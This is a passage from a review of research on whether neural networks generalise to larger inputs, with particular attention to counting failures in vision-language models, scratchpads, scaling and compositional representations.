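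The models that wrote proofs made fewer wrong classifications overall, but on statements with long proofs they often didn't finish, so they gave no answer. Adding a scratchpad to a classifier therefore brings back the problem of learning when to stop.

In a simpler experiment, Tong and colleagues tested whether a model could tell if one symbol leads to another along a chain. A scratchpad that always listed the whole chain worked much better than one that stopped at the target symbol. The full list is the same length for every question, so questions about distant symbols don't need longer scratchpads than the ones used in training.

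The format of the steps matters in other work too. In the comparison of training orders, transformers with written steps were near chance at twice the training length, but Huang, Wen and colleagues' transformers were nearly perfect on much longer lists when the task resembled turning a dial. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) describes scratchpads with task-specific structure that improve length generalisation, but notes that scratchpad methods often depend on careful prompts or supervision. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) reports that state space models, the group of recurrent networks that includes Mamba, achieved perfect length generalisation on various tasks after training on examples of tool use.

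Another way to avoid long scratchpads is to summarise the steps at intervals and continue from the summary. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tests this on Sudoku. Each segment stayed about as long as those in training, while the total amount of reasoning varied by orders of magnitude. The paper calls this much simpler than length generalisation, because the model never has to process an unusually long segment.

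A scratchpad for the matching rule could work similarly, by keeping a list of the kinds seen so far and comparing one new object with it at each step. But the list can contain six kinds before the seventh object, whereas a row of three never requires a comparison with more than two.

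## Do large pretrained models still fail on larger inputs?

Large pretrained models still fail on larger inputs, although the best now handle much larger inputs than most of the small networks described so far. The size at which they fail depends heavily on the task. Counting is the cleanest test because each added object raises the correct answer by one, and a tester can generate pictures with any number of objects.

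It is hard to know which sizes are new to a large pretrained model, because its training data include so many pictures. Scenes with many objects are often rare in the data rather than absent. PixMo-Count, a public set of photographs for teaching models to count, has about 36,900 training images. In *SITUATE*, Peinl, Tischler and colleagues (2026) report that 24,600 of these images show one to five objects, 255 show more than 15 and only 79 show more than 20. To be sure that a size is new, researchers have to train a model themselves.

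### A model that could count to 49

In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write answers to questions about pictures. Its vision and language parts had two layers each. The model had to count the black stones in pictures of 19 by 19 Go boards. The number of white stones varied independently enough that the model couldn't work out the count from the total area of the stones. Each stone filled exactly one patch, the small square of the picture that the model turns into a vector.

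The researchers first trained the language part to count up to 99 copies of a target character in strings of 361 characters. They then trained the whole model on boards with at most 49 black stones and continued the text exercises so that it wouldn't forget them. By the end, the model had written every number up to 99 in answer to a string, but no number above 49 in answer to a picture of a board.

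| Number to count | Characters in a string | Stones on a board |
|---|---|---|
| 0–49 | 100% | 100% |
| 50–99 | 100% | About 0% |
| 100–120 | Collapsed | About 0% |

Accumulated errors would lower accuracy gradually, so they can't explain why a model is always right about 49 stones and always wrong about 50. Input length can't explain it either, because every board has 361 patches regardless of the number of stones.

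### What the model still registered

To find out whether the model had lost track of the stones, Pang and colleagues trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier that takes a network's internal vectors as input. For each patch, the probe output 1 if it detected a black stone and 0 otherwise. Adding up these outputs gives what the researchers call the hidden number:

hidden number = probe(patch 1) + … + probe(patch 361)

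Pang and colleagues trained the probe only on boards with up to 49 stones, yet the hidden number was correct on boards with up to 120. The vision part therefore registered stones as reliably on crowded boards as on sparse ones. But the probe only detects single stones, and the researchers' formula adds them up, so the probe can't establish their stronger conclusion that the model holds the exact number internally.

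To test whether the model used these vectors to count, the researchers hid the patches of one to five black stones from the attention computation, using boards within the training range. With up to three stones hidden, the model's answer almost always fell by exactly the number hidden. With five hidden, it did so only about three quarters of the time. The researchers suspect that hiding so many patches disturbs the attention weights. But five patches out of 361 is a small change, so the model's way of counting seems to have been fragile even within the training range.

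In another test, the model received a board and a list of characters and had to write "True" if the board had as many stones as the list had characters, and "False" otherwise. It again trained on boards with at most 49 stones. Accuracy stayed above 70% for 50 to 99 stones, though it began to fall about halfway through that range. From 100 stones on, it was no better than the 50% expected from guessing. These results contradict the paper's introduction, which gives matching 110 items as an example of success.

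The comparison is informative because both possible answers occurred in training, so the model didn't have to write a number that it had never written for a picture. It did better than chance on boards it couldn't count. But a model that can work out the answer for 40% of the pairs and guesses on the rest would also score 70%. If the counts in the unequal pairs differed by a lot, a rough estimate would often be enough.

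### Had it learned to count?

Pang and colleagues conclude that the model represents number separately for pictures and for text, and that nothing links 75 stones to the written number 75 unless training supplies the link. They call this the fractured magnitude hypothesis. As evidence, they identified which attention heads in the language part each task needs, and found that the two sets shared no heads in 74% of cases. But the language part has only four heads, so if each task needed one head, chosen at random, the two would differ 75% of the time.

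The collapse at 100 characters is stronger evidence against the idea that the model could count but failed to apply this to pictures. A rule that adds one for each target character would keep working at 100. The model was perfect up to 99 characters and 49 stones, the largest numbers in its training, but not beyond. Pang and colleagues agree that it hadn't learned a rule that works for any number of characters.

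Missing labels are also part of the failure, because no training picture had an answer above 49. The wrong answers fit this, since most were 49, 5 or 6, or were missing altogether. The model writes numbers one digit at a time, so 57 is a 5 followed by a 7. In training, the only answer that began with 5 was 5 itself, so the model always had to stop after that digit. Some of the 5s and 6s could therefore be the correct first digit of a number in the fifties or sixties, where the model stopped too early. Likewise, no training answer had three digits, which could by itself explain the collapse at 100. Checking which boards produced the 5s and 6s would test whether the model was stopping too early.

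The paper also concludes that more data won't be enough to solve the problem, but none of its experiments varies the amount of data.

### The same tests on a pretrained model

Pang and colleagues repeated their tests on Qwen3-VL-32B, a pretrained model with 32 billion weights. They chose it because other open models couldn't reliably count even fewer than ten stones. They showed it six-by-six boards with up to 20 black stones and asked it to reason step by step. Its accuracy dropped after five stones, was close to guessing above eight and approached zero by 15. It did much better at counting characters in text.

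The probe again recovered the stones. The hidden number was off by less than 0.1 on average, and probes on the first 40 layers of the language part were over 99% accurate. As in the small model, information about every stone was available, but the answer was still wrong.

The two failures differ in other ways. Qwen3-VL-32B had almost certainly trained on pictures with 6 to 20 objects, and its wrong answers were spread widely around the correct number rather than clustered at a training limit.

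The result also depends on the pictures. Peinl and colleagues tested the same model on computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres, cones and cylinders, with questions whose answers ran from 0 to 15, and it got 79% right. All sixteen answers were equally common, so the model must have got some answers above eight right, because a model that missed all of those could have scored at most 56%.

### From 3 dots to 150

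In *Give the Model a Finger*, Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026) compared nine models on pictures of black dots and on two collections of photographs. For the dot pictures, they measured the largest number of dots up to which a model was exactly right at least 80% of the time, after smoothing the results.

They also gave the models simple drawing tools. A model could place a numbered tag at any point in the picture, and the program returned the tagged picture. Other tools enlarged part of the picture, greyed out objects or drew a grid. None of the tools detected objects, so the model had to find every object itself. The table shows the share of photographs in which each model counted the objects exactly, without tools and with tags.

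| Model | Exact range, dots | 2–10 objects | 2–10 objects, tags | 8–80 objects | 8–80 objects, tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3 | 74% | 76% | 22% | 19% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 6 | 62% | 58% | 11% | 17% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6 | 59% | 68% | 14% | 12% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7 | 66% | 79% | 25% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 7 | 71% | 71% | 23% | 22% |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 | 67% | 66% | 12% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 74% | 82% | 24% | 21% |
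| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 150 | 92% | 90% | 51% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 150 | 89% | 87% | 52% | 45% |

Some of the ranges are very uncertain. The 95% interval runs from 3 to 20 dots for Grok 4.20 and from 50 to 200 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even so, the two strongest Gemini models clearly count much further than most of the others. We don't know their training data, so we can't say whether 150 dots is more than they were trained on.

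Accumulated error could explain much of their decline on photographs. With 61 to 80 objects, the strongest models were right about 20% of the time. If errors are independent, that corresponds to an error rate of about 2.3% per object. At that rate, they would score about 87% on the photographs with 2 to 10 objects, slightly below their actual scores. On the same assumption, 80% accuracy with 150 dots corresponds to an error rate of 0.15% per dot. These models seem to make more mistakes per object on photographs than on dots, with no sign that their procedure stops working at a particular number of objects.

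Tags helped very little. Four of the nine models scored higher with them on the smaller photographs, but only Qwen3-VL-32B's gain was clearly more than chance. On the dots, tags raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score from 36% to 50%, but four other models clearly got worse.

One reason is that tags are useful only if the model points accurately. Gemini 3.7 Flash's tags were typically off by less than 0.2% of the picture's shorter side, while GPT-5 mini's were typically off by 4%. In crowded photographs, even the models that pointed well left objects out. Of every 100 objects, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite missed 38 and counted only about four twice.

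A consistent counting procedure should give the same total in any order. Jia and colleagues had models tag the same 68 pictures in two opposite orders. Gemini 3.7 Flash gave the same answer both times for 86% of the pictures, about as often as when it repeated the same order. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, agreement fell from 65% with the same order to 44% with opposite orders, partly because the reverse order was harder.

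Written reasoning didn't always help either. Gemini 3.7 Flash gave exact counts for up to 150 dots when asked for just a number, but only up to 80 when asked to explain its steps. On pictures with 80 or more dots, it wrote out a row-by-row count in six cases and was right in all of them. In the other 24 cases, it divided the picture into regions, estimated the number of dots in each and added the estimates. The total was right in only eight of those cases.

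The short answers also involved hidden reasoning. Gemini 3.7 Flash typically used about 480 hidden reasoning tokens before giving a number, and about 3,100 for pictures of 150 dots. It therefore did more computation on larger inputs, as a looped transformer or a model with a scratchpad can. Switching off hidden reasoning reduced GPT-5 mini's exact range from seven dots to two.

### The same model, a different limit

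A model's limit for counting dots doesn't apply to other scenes. *CountVideoBench* (Chapus, Crispim-Junior and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, on short videos of 5 to 50 identical cubes or spheres. No model gave the exact count for more than 27.6% of the videos.

The objects stayed still while the camera turned, and in 83% of the videos at least one object was out of view at some point. The models received ten frames from each video and had to recognize when the same object appeared in more than one frame, which isn't necessary when counting dots in a single picture.

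Every model gave certain numbers as answers more often than others, so accuracy didn't fall steadily as the number of objects rose. It was high when the correct answer was one of those numbers and low for the numbers next to them. A tester who tried only a few sizes could easily mistake a frequent answer for an ability to count.

The apparent size of objects also affects how well models count them. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoScope*, found that eight open models undercounted objects in aerial photographs, and that most of the models did so once a view contained more than about five objects. However, Qwen3-VL-8B was accurate to within 21% for up to 160 objects in small, enlarged views, while in large views at their original resolution it undercounted regardless of the number of objects.

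They then had a program split any view in which the model counted more than five objects, and add up the counts for the parts. In one photograph with 33 vehicles, the count rose from 10 to 30. Splitting keeps the number of objects in each part close to the range where the model is reliable, so the model doesn't have to extrapolate. Splitting too far causes other errors, because the model reports one or two objects on average in an empty part.

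### The newest models

The strongest models of late 2026 answer most simple questions correctly, but miscounting is still one of their main errors. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of them correctly on a single try.

The questions came in groups of four similar ones, and the researchers calculated how often a model would answer all four correctly four times in a row. GPT-6.2 Astra did so for 92% of the groups and Claude Opus 5.5 for 63%, although their single-try scores were only 6.6 points apart.

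Visual errors made up 73% of the wrong answers, and miscounting alone made up 23%. More than half of the counting errors were near misses, such as answers that were off by one. Extra reasoning helped little on visual tasks, since it can't correct an object that the model misread at the start. Reducing the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low lowered its score for consistently correct groups by 42 points on mathematical and symbolic tasks but by only 3 on visual ones.

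Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) report much lower scores in *HumanSightBench*. They gave eight models three tries at each question and marked it as solved if any answer was correct. The best score on counting was 27.5%, from GPT-6 Astra. For a picture with 106 rings of a given colour, it answered 56, 78 and 121. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), six slightly older models solved at most two of five pictures in each of four counting tasks, while people solved at least four on average.

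GPT-6 Astra scored 96.8% on the questions of Kelly and colleagues, so the choice of questions greatly affects the score. Su and colleagues removed questions that models already answered reliably, and Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so neither score estimates how often models miscount everyday pictures. The tests also don't vary the number of objects while keeping the rest of the picture the same, so they show that counting is still a weakness but not how that weakness changes with the number of objects.

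The evidence on long text problems is also incomplete. Hou and colleagues did vary the length, and found that leading models of 2025 collapsed after 7 to 344 repeated operations. Newer models can still contribute to very long arguments. Kelly and colleagues cite formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow equations. In formal verification, a program checks every step and can reject a mistake before later steps build on it, whereas a model that counts objects in a picture has no such check.

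### Does scale help?

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scale leads to compositional generalization*, make the strongest case that it does. They trained ordinary MLPs on tasks built from reusable modules. Each module is a matrix of weights, Θ. A task combines up to K of the M available modules, and the MLP has to reproduce the output

y = Ω · ReLU((z₁Θ₁ + … + z_MΘ_M) x)

Here x is the input and Ω is a final set of weights that all tasks share. The numbers z₁ to z_M determine how strongly each module contributes, and at most K of them are above zero. The MLP receives x and a description of the task.

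MLPs performed better on combinations left out of training when they were larger and trained on more tasks. In one set of experiments, with 16 modules and K = 3, they scored between 0.95 and 1.00 on these combinations, where 1 means perfect predictions. This held for six ways of describing the task, including a sentence and a few worked examples. The number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks.

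Redhardt and colleagues also proved that an MLP can approximate all the tasks to a given accuracy with a number of neurons proportional to M. Memorising each task separately would take exponentially more capacity as K grows. If training favours simpler solutions, this may explain why larger MLPs didn't memorise the training tasks.

The training tasks had to cover the possibilities well enough. The MLPs did worse if a module never occurred in training, if one group of modules never occurred together with the others, or if some modules were very rare. The version published at NeurIPS has the more cautious title *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*.

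These experiments tested new combinations but not larger inputs. The researchers tried several values of K, but the training and test tasks always had the same limit, so no MLP had to combine more modules than it had in training. An MLP trained on sums of up to three matrices could still fail on sums of seven, because the totals might be much larger. Redhardt and colleagues note that image generators get worse as a prompt combines more concepts.

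Scale can still help with larger inputs if the training data include some of them. For rows of seven shapes, the result suggests that a large enough network might need to train on only a small share of the ten million possible rows. That would raise the size at which the network starts to fail, but it wouldn't remove the limit.

Adding the missing sizes to the training data has had mixed results. Peinl and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on their generated scenes, which show 6 to 15 objects much more often than most photographs do. With step-by-step answers, its accuracy on similar scenes rose from 36% to 50%, but its accuracy on PixMo-Count photographs fell from 52% to 36%. Training on a mixture of generated scenes and photographs raised accuracy to 53% on the scenes and 60% on the photographs. The model needed examples of larger numbers in the same kinds of picture it was tested on.

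### Compositional representations without generalisation

A network can also represent its inputs as combinations of parts and still fail on new ones. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, begin with a formula for turning a structured input into a vector:

E = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + … + fₙ ⊗ rₙ) + b

Each f stands for a part, such as the word "cats", and each r for its role, such as the subject of the sentence. ⊗ means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. W and b convert the sum into a vector of the right size. Frady and colleagues built a similar code into their digit network by hand.

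McCoy and colleagues found that ordinary networks learn something close to this formula without being designed to. They replaced the internal vectors of several small networks and seven large language models with vectors calculated from the formula, and the networks' answers changed little. They also edited the vectors to change how a model interpreted a sentence. After they moved "clever" from one role to another, a model treated "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" as "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". In the language model GPT-OSS-20b, such edits had the intended effect about 90% of the time.

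Networks often fail on new combinations. In one earlier experiment, networks trained on "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence often made mistakes when it was the object. This is puzzling, because a network that simply multiplied the vector for "hedgehog" by the vector for "object" should handle the new combination correctly.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks may develop this structure only for the combinations they train on. They illustrate this with word2vec, an early method that stores a separate vector for each word. After training, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" was approximately the vector for "queen". This relationship arises because training adjusts all four vectors, not because word2vec's design requires it. If "queen" had never occurred in training, its vector would have stayed arbitrary and the relationship would have failed. They leave it to future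 work to test whether something similar happens in more complex networks.

They also fitted their formula without certain combinations of word and role, and it still predicted the networks' vectors for those combinations. This is good evidence that the networks build their vectors systematically. But the researchers didn't leave those combinations out of the networks' own training, so the test doesn't show how a network represents a combination that is new to it.

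The same argument applies to size. A network trained on rows of three shapes might have well-organised vectors for the first three places but an arbitrary vector for the seventh, as happens with learned position vectors.

Information about the parts is necessary for generalisation but not enough. Redhardt and colleagues proved that if a network handles nearly all combinations correctly, it must be possible to recover the components of each task. In the Go experiment, however, a probe recovered every stone on boards with up to 120 stones, but the model still couldn't count to 50.
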